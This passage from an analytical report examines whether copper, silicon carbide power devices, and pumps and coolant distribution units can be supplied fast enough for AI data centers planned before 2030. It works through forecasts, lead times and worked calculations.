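According to Yergin and colleagues, an average copper mine takes 17 years to open, and exploration, studies, permits and legal disputes take up more than 12 of them. That leaves less than five years for the rest, so a project that got its last permit at the end of 2026 might open in about 2031. Almost all the mines that will produce copper in 2030 are already operating or under construction, so higher prices can increase mined supply by then mainly through expansions of existing mines. Such expansions make up nearly half of the new supply on S&P Global's list of projects.

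The study's figure of 27 million tonnes for 2030 looks optimistic given the weak output of 2026. If mines produce about 22.8 million tonnes in 2026, output would have to grow by more than 4% a year to reach that figure. Growth of 2% a year would give only 24.7 million tonnes. With the study's other figures unchanged, its small surplus in 2030 would become a deficit of about 1.3 million tonnes, or 4% of demand. A deficit of that size seems at least as likely as a balanced market, and is about half the gap implied by BloombergNEF's figures.

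Expanding copper mines is also getting more expensive. South American mines got 1.3 tonnes of copper from every 100 tonnes of ore in 2000 and now get about 0.7, so they have to dig, crush and haul nearly twice as much rock for the same amount of copper. The IEA finds that the capital cost of expanding a mine, per tonne of capacity, has risen 65% since 2020.

Political and legal disputes can close a mine long before its ore runs out. Cobre Panama, one of the world's 15 largest copper mines, stopped production in November 2023 after Panama's Supreme Court struck down its contract. Its owner, First Quantum, had spent $11 billion on the mine. It was still shut in January 2026, though Panama's president had offered new talks. Because the mine is already built, a deal could add to copper supply well before 2030, which few new projects can do.

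After mining, most ore goes to a smelter, which melts out the copper, and then to a refinery. In ten years the world added 8 million tonnes of smelting capacity but only 3 million tonnes of the concentrated ore that smelters use. Smelters normally charge mines a processing fee, but they now compete so hard for ore that fees have fallen below zero and some smelters pay the mines instead. They survive by selling by-products such as gold, silver and sulfuric acid. China has about 40% of the world's smelting capacity and some of the lowest costs, so smelters elsewhere are more likely to close.

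Without more mining, new smelters can raise refined output only by using up stored ore and processing more scrap. Szombathy reports that refined output rose 1.7% in the first eight months of 2026 while mine output fell. If both rates held for the full year, mines would produce about 200,000 tonnes less than in 2025 and refineries about 480,000 tonnes more. Scrap and stored ore would have to supply the difference of nearly 700,000 tonnes. The supply of scrap might keep growing, but the stored ore would eventually run out. The Study Group nonetheless expects refined output to rebound in 2027 as more smelters open, according to Canadian Mining Journal's *Global copper surplus to more than triple by 2027* (2026). That forecast would be more reliable if mine output were growing again.

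The supply of sulfuric acid is a newer problem. Mines produce about a fifth of the world's refined copper without smelting, by dissolving the copper out of the ore with acid and recovering it with an electric current. Els (2026), in *Acid test*, reports that conflict in the Middle East and a Chinese export ban have severely disrupted the acid market, and that the IEA thinks the outlook for copper supply has "worsened considerably". If the acid shortage cut this kind of production by 5%, output would fall by about 280,000 tonnes a year, more than enough to turn the surplus the Study Group forecasts for 2026 into a deficit.

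### Stocks, tariffs and the price

Copper reached record prices in 2026 even though the Study Group expects a surplus that year, probably mainly because of where the spare metal is stored. In July 2025 the American government announced a 50% tariff on copper imports. Traders at first thought it would cover refined metal, and prices in New York jumped above those in London. The price difference shrank when the tariff turned out to apply mainly to semi-finished products such as wire. But companies kept storing metal in the United States, presumably in case a tariff on refined copper came later.

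EconoTimes reported in October 2026 that American copper stockpiles had passed a million tonnes. At the end of that month, the Shanghai exchange's warehouses held less than 45,000 tonnes, about 14 hours of world use. The Study Group counts metal in American warehouses as part of the surplus because nobody has used it, but a Chinese cable factory that needs copper this week can't use it. Nornickel similarly says that the surplus in its own forecast is being absorbed by companies that stockpile because of tariffs and investors who buy metal to hold.

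The stockpile is good news for American data centers because, at 30 tonnes per megawatt, a million tonnes would be enough for 33 gigawatts. It could also cover more than three years of deficits the size of the one Wood Mackenzie forecast for 2025, if the owners were willing to sell.

The copper price averaged about $9,500 a tonne in 2025 and reached $13,241 in London on January 6, 2026. In July the research firm BMI raised its forecast for the 2026 average to $12,700, citing supply problems, tariffs and optimism about AI (Els, 2026, *BMI hikes copper price forecast 6.7% on supply deficits*). The New York price peaked at about $15,000 in September. It fell 12.6% in the first 18 days of November, according to MarketWatch, and ended the month at about $12,000.

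Forecasts of copper prices have been no more accurate than forecasts of the balance between supply and demand. BloombergNEF once thought that copper might reach $13,500 by 2028, according to *AI boom pushes copper toward a supply crunch, BNEF warns*. Copper reached that price in 2026, without the predicted shortage. In mid-November 2026, Szombathy reported that IKB expected a price of about $14,500 at the end of the year, and within days the New York price was $2,000 below that forecast.

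AI probably affected the price more through investors than through orders for copper. MarketWatch quotes Jacob White of Sprott Asset Management as saying that investors selling chip stocks were also liquidating the rest of their portfolios, which was affecting copper. World copper use grew only 1.4% in the first eight months of 2026, and IKB attributes all of that growth to China. Some of the copper may have reached American data centers inside Chinese equipment, but most new AI capacity is outside China, so a large surge in demand from AI should have been visible there too.

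### Busbar and cable

Refined copper leaves the refinery in heavy flat plates called cathodes, which a data center can't use directly. One factory melts the plates and casts them into rod, and another draws the rod into wire, twists the wires together and insulates them to make cable. Busbar makers shape copper into flat bars, then cut, punch, bend and often coat them with another metal. Busway, which encloses busbars in a housing, also needs insulation and joints.

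American tariff policy makes these products harder to get than the metal itself. The 50% tariff applies to imported wire and other semi-finished products but not to refined copper, so American buyers have plenty of metal but fewer cheap sources of finished parts. Yergin and colleagues report that American transformer prices rose nearly 45% between 2020 and 2025, and that switchgear and panelboard prices rose similarly. They blame both material costs and the tariff, but the tariff came too late to explain most of the rise.

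Ordinary cable should not be scarce for long, judging by the quantities involved. Construction worldwide uses about 7.5 million tonnes of copper a year, mostly in wires and pipes. AI data centers would need 0.16–0.88 million tonnes on site, or 2–12% of that. Chinese construction is also slowing, which should free some capacity at cable factories. Rack busbars need much less copper, at a few thousand tonnes a year.

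Specialized products are a bigger risk. A factory that makes house wiring can't easily switch to liquid-cooled busbars for 10,000 amperes, or to busway that a hyperscaler has tested and approved. These products have fewer suppliers, and a new supplier has to pass the customer's tests. But the work is metalworking, and a manufacturer can add presses and plating lines much faster than a mining company can open a mine. A builder who is waiting more than two years for a large transformer also has plenty of time to order busway.

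None of the copper forecasts includes the capacity of the factories that make busway. Busway could therefore arrive on time even if Wood Mackenzie is right about a copper deficit, or months late even if the Study Group is right about a surplus. A builder planning to open in 2028 would learn more from a busway manufacturer's quoted delivery date than from any copper forecast.

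## Whether silicon carbide devices will be scarce when AI racks need them

Factories can make far more silicon carbide (SiC) wafers than customers want to buy. The industry expanded for a boom in electric cars that came more slowly than expected, and by 2025 about half of its capacity for the early manufacturing stages was idle. Yet Infineon (2026), the largest maker of power chips, told analysts in May that it was confirming orders for the next fiscal year "where capacity allows". A wafer must go through several more stages before it becomes a switch that a power-rack manufacturer will accept, so finished switches can be scarce while wafers are plentiful. For AI data centers, the risk of such a shortage is greatest between 2028 and 2030, when the densest racks will need 800 volts and the industry's spare capacity may be gone.

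### From powder to a tested switch

Manufacturers first heat silicon carbide powder in a furnace above 2,000°C until it turns to vapor. The vapor settles on a seed crystal and makes it grow. After a week or more the crystal is only a few centimeters thick, whereas a silicon manufacturer can pull a crystal more than a meter long from molten silicon in a few days. Sawing the crystal into wafers and polishing them is slow too, because silicon carbide is almost as hard as diamond.

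The next stage is epitaxy, in which a reactor deposits a thin, very pure layer of silicon carbide on the wafer. This layer withstands the voltage in the finished switch. It is about 10 micrometers thick for a 1,200-volt device and roughly ten times that for a 10,000-volt one. A device factory then builds transistors in the layer, and a packaging plant cuts the wafer into chips and seals each one in a case that carries current and removes heat.

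The manufacturer has to qualify a silicon carbide device by showing that it will last. Standard tests keep samples hot and under high voltage for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. The customer then tests the device in its own power supply, which can take several more months.

Manufacturers rarely publish how long each stage takes to expand, but the differences are fairly clear. A company with space in an existing building can add crystal furnaces or epitaxy reactors one at a time, probably within about a year. A new device factory takes longer. Wolfspeed spent about two years building one in Mohawk Valley, New York, which opened in 2022. After opening, a factory needs more time before most of its chips work. Some chip tests also run for 1,000 hours, and extra spending can't shorten them.

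Larger wafers increase output without more factories. The industry is moving from 150-millimeter to 200-millimeter wafers, which increases the area of each wafer by a factor of (200 ÷ 150)² = 1.78. *Power electronics outlook 2026* (James) finds that the glut has sped up this change because manufacturers are under pressure to cut costs. But customers usually want to retest devices after a change of wafer size, so the extra chips don't all become usable at once.

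### Idle factories and full order books

The silicon carbide glut comes from a wave of investment between 2019 and 2024. James, using figures from the research firm Yole, reports that in 2025 the early stages of production ran at about 50% of capacity and device factories at about 70%. Yole expected the downturn to last until 2027 or 2028.

Wolfspeed, which makes both wafers and devices and went through bankruptcy in 2025, is an extreme case of underused capacity. According to Semiconductor Today's *Wolfspeed’s revenue rebounds by 3.6% in September quarter to $155m*, the company's revenue was 21% lower than a year earlier and didn't cover its manufacturing costs, mainly because its factories were underused. Wolfspeed would need to run its Mohawk Valley factory at only 25–30% of capacity to cover those costs, which would still leave at least 70% unused. The company spent $11 million on buildings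 and equipment in the quarter, down from $104 million a year earlier.

Wolfspeed's wafer business is doing worse than its device business. Sales of materials were $78.4 million in the quarter to June 2025, according to Semiconductor Today's *Wolfspeed’s device revenue rebound driven by AI data center business*, and fell by half to $38.2 million in the quarter to September 2026. Wolfspeed blames weak demand and stronger competition. Much of that competition is Chinese. Li (2026), in *China's SiC race shifts from EVs to AI data centers*, reports that the Chinese company SICC has overtaken Wolfspeed, presumably in wafers, SICC's main business. The American lead in crystal growth that Golden described may therefore be gone.

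Infineon's order backlog rose by €4 billion in the first three months of 2026 to around €25 billion, and the company put it at close to €30 billion at the end of June. Infineon's *Q3 FY 2026 concluded with record sales driven by strong AI business* (2026) describes agreements, some signed and some still under negotiation, in which AI customers reserve capacity for several years. Together they are worth high single-digit billions of euros. Evertiq's *Infineon expects more than 20% growth* (2026) reports that the company plans to invest €3.0–3.5 billion in the year to September 2027, partly in more silicon carbide capacity at Kulim, Malaysia.

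These figures are weaker evidence of a silicon carbide shortage than they appear. Infineon's backlog covers all its products, including microcontrollers for cars, and its data center sales include silicon and gallium nitride as well as silicon carbide. Infineon also recently extended its contract to buy wafers from Wolfspeed, which has plenty to sell.

Power supply makers can't easily replace one company's silicon carbide switches with another's, so one supplier can have a full order book while another has an idle factory. A power supply maker that has approved only Infineon's part, for example, will wait for Infineon to supply it. Two 1,200-volt devices may need different gate voltages, switch at different speeds or have different pins. James notes that such differences can change the layout of a circuit board, and that testing a second source adds time and cost.

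This kind of shortage should be shorter than one that requires a new factory, because an idle production line can start making Wolfspeed's part once a customer approves it. The Taiwanese power supply maker LITEON has already qualified Wolfspeed's devices for its 800-volt power rack and for the power supplies inside computing racks, according to Semiconductor Today's *Wolfspeed and LITEON partner on 800VDC power solutions*. If LITEON's competitors start testing soon and it takes six months to a year, they could have a second source by the end of 2027.

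Wolfspeed's sales are the best evidence against a severe shortage now. Its revenue from AI data centers more than doubled over the past year, but in the quarter to September 2026 it was no higher than in the previous quarter. If AI racks were idle for lack of silicon carbide, a company with approved parts and spare factory capacity should have sold more. Wolfspeed reports that data center orders are accelerating, and orders come before revenue, so demand could be much higher by the spring.

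Chinese device makers are another source of supply. Cao (2026), in *As AI pushes data centres to breaking point*, reports that several are betting on data centers and that one, Basic Semiconductor, is preparing to sell shares to the public. American data center companies may be reluctant to depend on them. James describes Western manufacturers keeping at least one approved supplier outside China, which limits how much Chinese factories could help in an emergency. But Chinese factories can still supply customers in China who would otherwise buy from Infineon or Wolfspeed.

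### When AI racks will need 800 volts

Nobody has to use 800 VDC yet. According to Bontigui and colleagues, Google and Meta are adopting it early because it saves some energy and prepares them for denser racks. Nvidia's current Vera Rubin racks accept either AC or 800 VDC, but Kyber racks accept only 800 VDC. A Kyber rack can still go into an ordinary AC building if a power rack beside it converts the power to 800 VDC.

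The dates below combine Bontigui and colleagues' forecast with the schedule that Huntington and Tu give for Nvidia's designs.

| Equipment | Expected date | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Power rack beside the computing racks | In production from the third quarter of 2026 | AC straight to the rack |
| Rectifier at the end of a row | Third quarter of 2027 at the earliest | AC or power racks |
| Kyber computing racks | 2027–2028 | None at the rack, which needs 800 volts |
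| Central rectifier for a whole hall | Late 2028 or 2029 | Power racks |
| Solid-state transformer at scale | 2029 or later | Ordinary transformer and rectifier |

Electrical rules and a shortage of trained technicians could slow the move to 800 VDC, giving switch makers more time. The American electrical code should start to cover 800 VDC in its 2029 edition, but Bontigui and colleagues expect that edition to be incomplete. Until then, builders need local approval for each site, which is manageable for Google but hard for a small data center company. Delta's chairman has already blamed late American projects partly on a lack of technicians trained in high-voltage DC.

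The size of the demand is less certain than the dates. Bontigui and colleagues expect the "incremental capacity" that runs on 800 VDC to reach about 39 gigawatts by 2030. This could mean 39 gigawatts in total by then, or 39 gigawatts added in 2030 alone. Their market estimates fit the second meaning better:

- Power racks: $11 billion of sales in 2028 ÷ $0.5 million per megawatt = 22 gigawatts
- Solid-state transformers: $13 billion of sales in 2030 ÷ $1.25 million per megawatt = 10 gigawatts

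If the total were 39 gigawatts, these two items would leave only 7 for 2026, 2027, 2029 and everything else in 2030, which is hard to believe when they expect adoption to keep rising. But 39 gigawatts in one year would exceed the average of 37 a year that Gartner's forecast implies for all the world's data centers between 2025 and 2030. That reading would require an enormous build-out, most of it on 800 VDC. Supply is worth testing against both readings.

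### Doing without 1,200-volt silicon carbide

Switching to 800 VDC requires fewer additional switches than one might expect, because an ordinary server power supply already works in two steps. It converts AC to high-voltage DC, then steps this down to about 50 volts. An 800-volt system moves the first step to the power rack and leaves the second in the computing rack. Bontigui and colleagues put the efficiency of the two steps at 97.5% and 97.0%, or 94.6% combined, compared with 94% for the single power supply they replace. The main change for switch makers is that the voltage between the steps is now 800 volts, so more switches need a 1,200-volt rating.

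Silicon IGBTs can do the first step. Central rectifiers for a whole hall would use IGBTs or thyristors, another mature silicon device, rated at 1,200–1,700 volts. IGBTs need larger coils and filters, which would be a serious problem in a crowded power rack but much less of one in an electrical room or an outdoor container.

The loss of efficiency is also small at that scale. Bontigui and colleagues estimate that 86.5% of the incoming power reaches the chips when power racks do the conversion, and 86.9% when central rectifiers do it. Large rectifiers are more efficient than small ones, and distributing DC through the hall avoids some losses, so together these gains make up for the slower switches. The main drawback is that the building needs DC busway, DC circuit breakers and approval to use them. A builder who has already installed AC busway can't switch to a central rectifier when a shipment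 of silicon carbide is late. A rectifier at the end of the row is a more practical fallback, because the AC equipment upstream can stay as it is.

The second step, from 800 volts to 50, has to fit inside the computing rack, and in Kyber's case onto the computing tray. IGBTs switch too slowly for this step. Silicon carbide's main competitor here is gallium nitride, which switches even faster but usually withstands only 650 volts. Designers can put two gallium nitride switches in series so that each takes about 400 volts, or use the split supply that Google, Meta and Microsoft specified.

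There is good evidence that gallium nitride works for this step. Borecraft reports that STMicroelectronics has demonstrated an 800-volt gallium nitride converter that is more than 98% efficient, and that Texas Instruments has shown one that converts 800 volts to 6 in a single unit at 97.6%. Both results were probably obtained under favorable conditions, but they exceed the 97% that Bontigui and colleagues assume. Using gallium nitride therefore loses little or no efficiency, and it saves space.

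The split supply has drawbacks. It needs a third conductor to every rack, and the connectors have to make and break contact in the right order to avoid voltage spikes. Two switches in series also need two gate drivers, which are in short supply. Nvidia has chosen a two-wire 800-volt system, so a power supply maker that serves both Nvidia and Google has to design and test two products. Builders who rely on gallium nitride would also depend more on Chinese gallium.

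Some stages need silicon carbide but not a 1,200-volt rating. Compound Semiconductor's *Rohm SiC MOSFET adopted in HVDC AI servers* describes a 750-volt device, from the Japanese manufacturer Rohm, in a rack's battery backup unit. Even in an 800-volt system, the supply voltage to the battery pack is only about 560 volts, so the 750-volt device has enough margin. Using such devices spreads demand over more kinds of device, though it doesn't save any wafers.

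Builders can also stay with AC for any rack before Kyber. Bontigui and colleagues estimate that moving to power racks while keeping the central UPS raises efficiency from 82.0% to 83.7%, so a builder who stays with AC uses about 2% more grid power for the same computing. At a site that is short of power, that means about 2% fewer chips. This is a much smaller loss than a six-month delay, and staying with AC requires no new approvals.

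Angel Liu, in *SiC and GaN demand reshapes design, reliability and supply stability* (2026), reports research by the Global Electronics Association and the data company Accuris finding that the choice between silicon carbide and gallium nitride affects product design and manufacturing as well as the parts list. Substitution is therefore easiest before the design is fixed. A power supply maker that prepares a gallium nitride version in 2027 will have an alternative ready in 2029, instead of spending much of a shortage testing one.

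### Solid-state transformers

The silicon carbide devices most likely to be scarce are those rated at 3,300 volts and above, which solid-state transformers need to take power directly from a medium-voltage line. Such a transformer converts the incoming AC to DC, passes the power through a small transformer that runs at 20,000 cycles a second or more, and produces 800 volts DC. The high frequency lets the core shrink by about 90%. Gallium nitride can't replace silicon carbide in the first stage because the voltage is far too high.

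Manufacturers still make only limited quantities of 3,300-volt devices, and Bontigui and colleagues describe their supply as a constraint on transformers of this kind. Devices for higher voltages are newer. Wolfspeed began selling a 10,000-volt switch as a bare chip in March 2026. Navitas, which sells "ultra-high voltage" silicon carbide devices, promotes them in *Redefining Data Center Power* (2025) for converting 13,800 or 34,500 volts directly to 800.

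Solid-state transformers are not ready either. Many demonstrations at a June 2026 trade fair were based on fast chargers for electric vehicles and converted 12,000 volts AC to 1,500 volts DC, according to TechInsights' *PCIM 2026 Confirms Datacenter Power as the Semiconductor Industry's Most Pressing Challenge*. Many large AI sites need to convert 34,500 volts to 800. Huntington and Tu expect the next generation of transformers toward 2029. As of May 2026, no supplier had completed the American safety certification for data center use.

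Data center builders can manage without solid-state transformers. An ordinary transformer followed by a rectifier does the same job, and researchers at ETH Zurich found that this combination can be just as efficient if the rectifier uses silicon carbide. The combination is also cheaper. Bontigui and colleagues estimate that a solid-state transformer costs $1.0–1.5 million per megawatt, compared with about $0.75 million for the equipment it replaces. In their model, it is only half a percentage point more efficient than a central rectifier, far less than the 15% advantage that suppliers advertise for the whole power system.

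A shortage of 3,300-volt devices would delay solid-state transformers and keep builders dependent on ordinary medium-voltage transformers for longer, but it wouldn't stop data centers. The longest waits are for the much larger transformers that connect a site to the high-voltage grid, and solid-state transformers wouldn't end those waits.

### How much silicon carbide AI would take

Yole expects sales of silicon carbide power devices to reach $11 billion in 2031, growing by 20% a year from 2025, according to Compound Semiconductor's *Power SiC enters the AI age, says Yole*. That implies sales of $3.7 billion in 2025 (11 ÷ 1.2⁶) and $9.2 billion in 2030. Golden's figure for 2024 was only $2.1 billion. Sales can't have grown by three-quarters during a slump in the car market, so the two figures must cover different products.

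There is no published figure for the silicon carbide in a megawatt of AI capacity, but Borecraft reports two dollar estimates for power semiconductors of all kinds. The American chipmaker onsemi estimates nearly $100,000 for a one-megawatt rack, about double its earlier figure. Infineon estimates $12,000–15,000 for a 130-kilowatt rack, which is equivalent to $92,000–115,000 per megawatt.

These totals are probably too low. Infineon earned €1.7 billion (about $2 billion) from AI data centers in the year to September 2026, according to Trend's *Infineon mit Rekordquartal und optimistischem Ausblick* (2026). If builders added 15 gigawatts of AI capacity in that year, Infineon alone sold about $134,000 of power chips per megawatt. The rack figures may leave out equipment elsewhere in the building, and some of the chips Infineon sold will go into racks that start running later.

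For silicon carbide alone, though, $100,000 per megawatt is a high estimate. A whole power rack, including its batteries, cabinet and cables, costs about $500,000 per megawatt. Borecraft also cites a TrendForce projection that silicon carbide and gallium nitride together will reach just over 30% of data center power systems by 2030. If that is a share of spending on power chips, the two materials would account for about $30,000 of onsemi's $100,000.

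The table applies both allowances to both readings of the 39-gigawatt forecast. The percentages compare the result with the $9.2 billion market that Yole's forecast implies for 2030.

| 800 VDC capacity | At $30,000 per megawatt | At $100,000 per megawatt |
|---|---|---|
| 39 GW spread over 2027–2030 | $0.3 billion a year (3%) | $1.0 billion a year (11%) |
| 39 GW in 2030 alone | $1.2 billion (13%) | $3.9 billion (43%) |

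In three of the four cases, factories existing in 2025 could supply most or all of the silicon carbide devices AI racks need if other demand stayed the same. Device factories running at 70% of capacity made about $3.7 billion of devices, so at 90% they would make about $1.1 billion more. The early stages of production have even more spare capacity.

The fourth case would strain supply. AI would need about 70% of the growth in silicon carbide sales that Yole expects between 2025 and 2030, while Yole expects cars to remain the largest market throughout. The industry would have to expand much faster than Yole expects, or many builders would have to use IGBTs and gallium nitride instead. This case is unlikely because it combines the higher reading of the capacity forecast with the generous allowance for each megawatt, but it shows how much demand would have to grow before existing plans were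 clearly inadequate.

Yole thinks that past investment will "secure the supply" for data centers. That is reasonable for the next year or two, but the current glut could lead to a shortage around 2029. If the downturn ends in 2027 or 2028, as Yole expects, cars will be using up the spare capacity just as Kyber arrives. A company that wants a new device factory running in 2029 has to decide by about 2027, while prices are still low and competitors are losing money. Infineon is expanding, but Wolfspeed plans no new sites, and James reports that the schedule for Bosch's $1.9 billion factory in California depends on demand recovering.

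Manufacturers overestimated demand from electric cars, which caused the glut, and have underestimated demand from AI. In February 2026, Infineon expected €1.5 billion of AI revenue that fiscal year and €2.5 billion the next, according to Reuters' *Infineon boosts investment to meet demand from AI data centres* (2026). It earned €1.7 billion, and now expects about €4 billion from data centers of all kinds the following year. If AI's share of data center revenue stays the same, about €3.1 billion of that will come from AI, a quarter more than Infineon expected nine months earlier.

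The research firm IDTechEx forecasts that the market for power electronics in data centers will grow 2.5-fold by 2036, or a little under 10% a year over a decade. Infineon expects its data center sales to rise by about 80% in one year. The two figures measure different things, but IDTechEx's forecast seems likely to be too low. If Yole's forecast were also too low, AI demand would be closer to the most difficult case in the table.

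### The shortage of silicon power chips

In August 2026, Jay Liu reported a general shortage of power semiconductors and analog chips, which suppliers expected to last at least two years. Most of these are made of silicon, on different production lines from silicon carbide, which needs much hotter furnaces and other special equipment. Idle silicon carbide factories therefore can't do much to relieve the shortage.

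Lead times for silicon parts have grown. Citing companies in the supply chain, Angel Liu reports in *AI server demand tightens power device supply* (2026) that rush orders had pushed standard lead times from 180 days to 270. The article concerns Cystech Electronics, a Taiwanese company that designs MOSFETs and diodes and has other companies make them. Both chip factories and packaging plants were short of capacity.

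The 270 days, about 39 weeks, falls within the 30–45 weeks in Fusion Worldwide's baseline scenario. But that range covers both silicon carbide devices and microcontrollers, which are made of silicon. There is little other public evidence of long waits for silicon carbide, and Wolfspeed's idle factory suggests that any such waits are for particular approved parts.

The silicon shortage can still delay a power rack even if all its silicon carbide is in stock, because its converters need silicon gate drivers and control chips. Their silicon carbide switches may also have to wait for space in the same busy packaging plants as silicon chips.

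A shortage of silicon voltage regulators threatens far more AI capacity than a shortage of silicon carbide. A builder who can't get silicon carbide can use AC racks or IGBT rectifiers, but every AI chip needs silicon voltage regulators beside it, whether the rack runs on AC or 800 VDC. If each regulator stage handles 50 amperes, a plausible figure, a chip that draws 2,300 amperes needs at least 46 stages.

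## Whether pumps and coolant distribution units can be made fast enough

Manufacturers can probably make enough pumps for the AI data centers planned before 2030, because each megawatt needs only a few and many companies already make similar ones. Coolant distribution units (CDUs), which combine pumps with heat exchangers, valves and controls, are a bigger risk. One manufacturer reported a severe shortage of them in 2025, and cooling companies still had large order backlogs in 2026. Public reports give no current delivery times for CDUs, so it is hard to say how much of the shortage remains.

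### How much pumping a megawatt needs

The coolant flow depends on the heat it has to carry:

heat removed = mass flow × specific heat × temperature rise

Specific heat is the energy that warms a kilogram of the coolant by one degree, which is 4.18 kilojoules for water. For one megawatt of chips and a rise of 10°C:

- Mass flow: 1,000 ÷ (4.18 × 10) = 24 kilograms a second
- Volume: about 1,430 liters a minute

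Real equipment comes close to this. Trane Technologies (2026) lists a one-megawatt CDU that removes 1,004 kilowatts with a flow of 1,500 liters a minute and a 10°C rise. It needs slightly more flow than it would with pure water because the coolant is a quarter propylene glycol, which carries a little less heat.

The pumps use little power. Their power draw equals pressure times flow, divided by efficiency, so at 200 kilopascals and 60% efficiency they draw about 8 kilowatts, less than 1% of the chips' load. Trane Technologies (2025) rates the power draw of its one-megawatt unit at 23 kilowatts, including 11 for each of two pumps, presumably to allow for higher pressures and for both pumps running at once. Google's two-megawatt Deschutes coolant distribution unit needs much more pressure, around 550–620 kilopascals (Google, 2026). At 60% efficiency, its pumps would draw about 30 kilowatts,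 or 1.5% of the heat they help remove.

Builders need more pumps for backup than for the coolant flow itself. If each one-megawatt CDU has one working pump and one spare, and builders install a spare CDU for every four they need, they buy 2.5 pumps for each one the heat requires. At that ratio, adding 8–22 gigawatts of AI capacity a year would take 20,000–55,000 CDU pumps.

The building's own water loop also needs pumps, but several can share one spare. A British data center described by Grundfos, a Danish pump maker, has seven pumps for a cooling load of about 11 megawatts, and six can supply the full flow. At that ratio, the same AI capacity would need another 5,000–14,000 pumps a year.

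### What makes a pump suitable

In an ordinary pump, the motor turns a shaft that passes through the casing, and a seal around the shaft keeps the liquid in. The seal wears and can eventually leak, which is a serious risk next to racks worth millions of dollars. In a sealless pump, no shaft passes through the casing. Either the motor's rotor runs inside the coolant, or magnets outside the casing turn magnets inside it.

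Grundfos (2026) has designed a sealless pump for coolant distribution units (CDUs). The coolant cools the motor, which has permanent magnets and no ball bearings, and Grundfos says the pump can run for more than ten years without maintenance. But CDUs don't have to use sealless pumps. Gates' *ThermalPro Electric Water Pumps* (2024) describes a range of data center pumps that have a mechanical seal between the wet and dry sides.

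The pump's metals, plastics and rubber must also suit the coolant. Some combinations of metals corrode, and the debris can block the fine channels in the cold plates. Lenovo Press describes guidelines from ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers, on these "wetted materials" and on coolant chemistry.

CDU pumps also need variable-speed motors, because the heat from the chips changes with their workload. Data Center Frontier's *Unpacking CDU Motors*, an article sponsored by the cooling company nVent, describes drives that match the coolant flow to the heat. In a fixed loop, a pump's power use falls roughly with the cube of its speed, so a pump running at 80% speed uses about half as much power as it does at full speed.

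CDUs have to be very reliable. According to StorageReview's *Inside Google's plan to deliver 1MW racks and cool them too*, Google's CDUs have been available 99.999% of the time since 2020, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year. Customers therefore test a new CDU before buying many, and chip makers run their own approval programs. Vertiv's 2.3-megawatt unit qualified for Nvidia's program in October 2026, according to Gadgets Magazine's *VERTIV COOLCHIP CDU 2300 QUALIFIES AS NVIDIA DSX READY FOR AI FACTORIES* (2026). A new manufacturer may still be waiting for approval after its factory is working.

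### How quickly manufacturers can expand

Grundfos, the German company Wilo and the American company Xylem lead the market for CDU pumps, according to MarketsandMarkets' *Data Center Cooling CDU Pumps Market*. Flowserve is a smaller competitor. All four also sell pumps for other uses, so they already have foundries, motor suppliers and engineers.

A company with an existing design can start supplying a data center customer in about a year. Concentric, a Swedish company that makes pumps mainly for vehicles, won its first such order in January 2024 and planned to start production in early 2025, according to DCNN's *Concentric AB wins business nomination in liquid cooling market*.

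New factories take longer. Grundfos (2025) announced one in Texas in May 2025, planned to start building in early 2026 and expected the first production lines to run in the last quarter of 2027. Alfa Laval's *North America’s Largest Heat Transfer Manufacturer to Double Capacity* (2026) describes an expansion in Virginia that will double the site's output of heat exchangers.

| Company | Expansion | Announced | Due | Approximate time |
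|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentric | Production of a data center pump | January 2024 | Early 2025 | 1 year |
| Grundfos | Pump factory in Texas | May 2025 | Late 2027 | 2.5 years |
| Alfa Laval | Twice the heat exchanger output in Virginia | February 2026 | Mid-2028 | 2.3 years |

These times are short enough to affect supply before 2030. A company that decided to build a pump factory at the end of 2026 could have it running by mid-2029.

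Grundfos (2026) reported "exceptionally strong demand" from data centers in the first half of the year and is spending 400 million Danish kroner (roughly $60 million) to make 50% more high-efficiency motors in Mexico and Hungary. Its total sales grew by only 7.7% in the same period, so data centers are still a fairly small part of its business. Its new Texas factory will mainly serve water utilities and commercial buildings. If pumps became scarce, Grundfos could probably give more of this capacity to data centers.

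### Heat exchangers, couplings and other parts

A CDU manufacturer with enough pumps can still run short of other parts. Danfoss sells CDU makers parts including heat exchangers, motor drives, sensors, valves, strainers and controllers. The drives contain power semiconductors, so the shortage of silicon power chips could delay cooling equipment as well as power racks.

Each rack also needs quick-disconnect couplings, which let a technician remove a computing tray without spilling coolant. Demand for these couplings is growing faster than the number of racks because builders have started to cool more components with liquid. A Danfoss engineer said in an interview that liquid cooling used to cover only the processors but was spreading to other parts (Stevens, 2026, *Liquid cooling supply chain demands mean building past forecasts*). A distributor of Danfoss hoses and couplings described orders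 for parts that customers needed "yesterday".

Danfoss prepares for such orders by buying more material than its customers' forecasts call for. That is sensible for one company, but if every supplier does the same, orders for basic parts grow faster than the number of data centers. Some of today's backlog may therefore become surplus stock.

The research firm Omdia expects sales of manifolds, pipes, fittings and valves to reach almost $1.8 billion in 2027, compared with $1 billion for coolant distribution units. It also expects demand for cold plates to rise from 4 million a year at the end of 2025 to more than 9 million within three years. Upsite cites these figures in its article *In the Absence of a Liquid Cooling Supply Chain* (2026) and doubts that manufacturers can keep up. The company sells products for air-cooled data centers, and it recommends using more air cooling, which could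 save liquid cooling equipment for the densest AI racks, where air cooling can't replace it.

### The CDU shortage of 2025

In the spring of 2025, Joe Capes, chief executive of the CDU maker LiquidStack, told Fierce Network that demand for CDUs was four to five times supply. He also reported year-long waits at a competitor. LiquidStack had just doubled its American manufacturing capacity, so it had more CDUs to sell.

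The ratio is hard to believe if it refers to finished data centers waiting for equipment. In that case, manufacturers could have supplied only 20–25% of the CDUs builders needed, and most liquid-cooled sites would have opened late or not at all. But the largest AI data centers kept doubling in capacity every seven months, according to Epoch AI. Capes may have been comparing several years of planned projects with one year of output. Buyers who expect a long wait also tend to ask several manufacturers for the same equipment, which makes demand look higher than it is. The year-long waits are more plausible, although Capes had heard about them secondhand.

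LiquidStack wanted its two factories to make enough coolant distribution units for 3 gigawatts of capacity. If that is an annual figure, this fairly small company could have supplied the units for 14–38% of the AI capacity that builders are likely to add each year. Vertiv, CoolIT and others were expanding at the same time.

Larger companies then bought some of the specialists. Trane Technologies (2026), a big air conditioning manufacturer, completed its purchase of LiquidStack in March 2026. The water treatment company Ecolab now owns CoolIT. *DCF Tours* (Vincent, 2026) describes CoolIT's Calgary factory moving from specialized engineering to industrial-scale production. The new owners have more money for factories than the specialists had.

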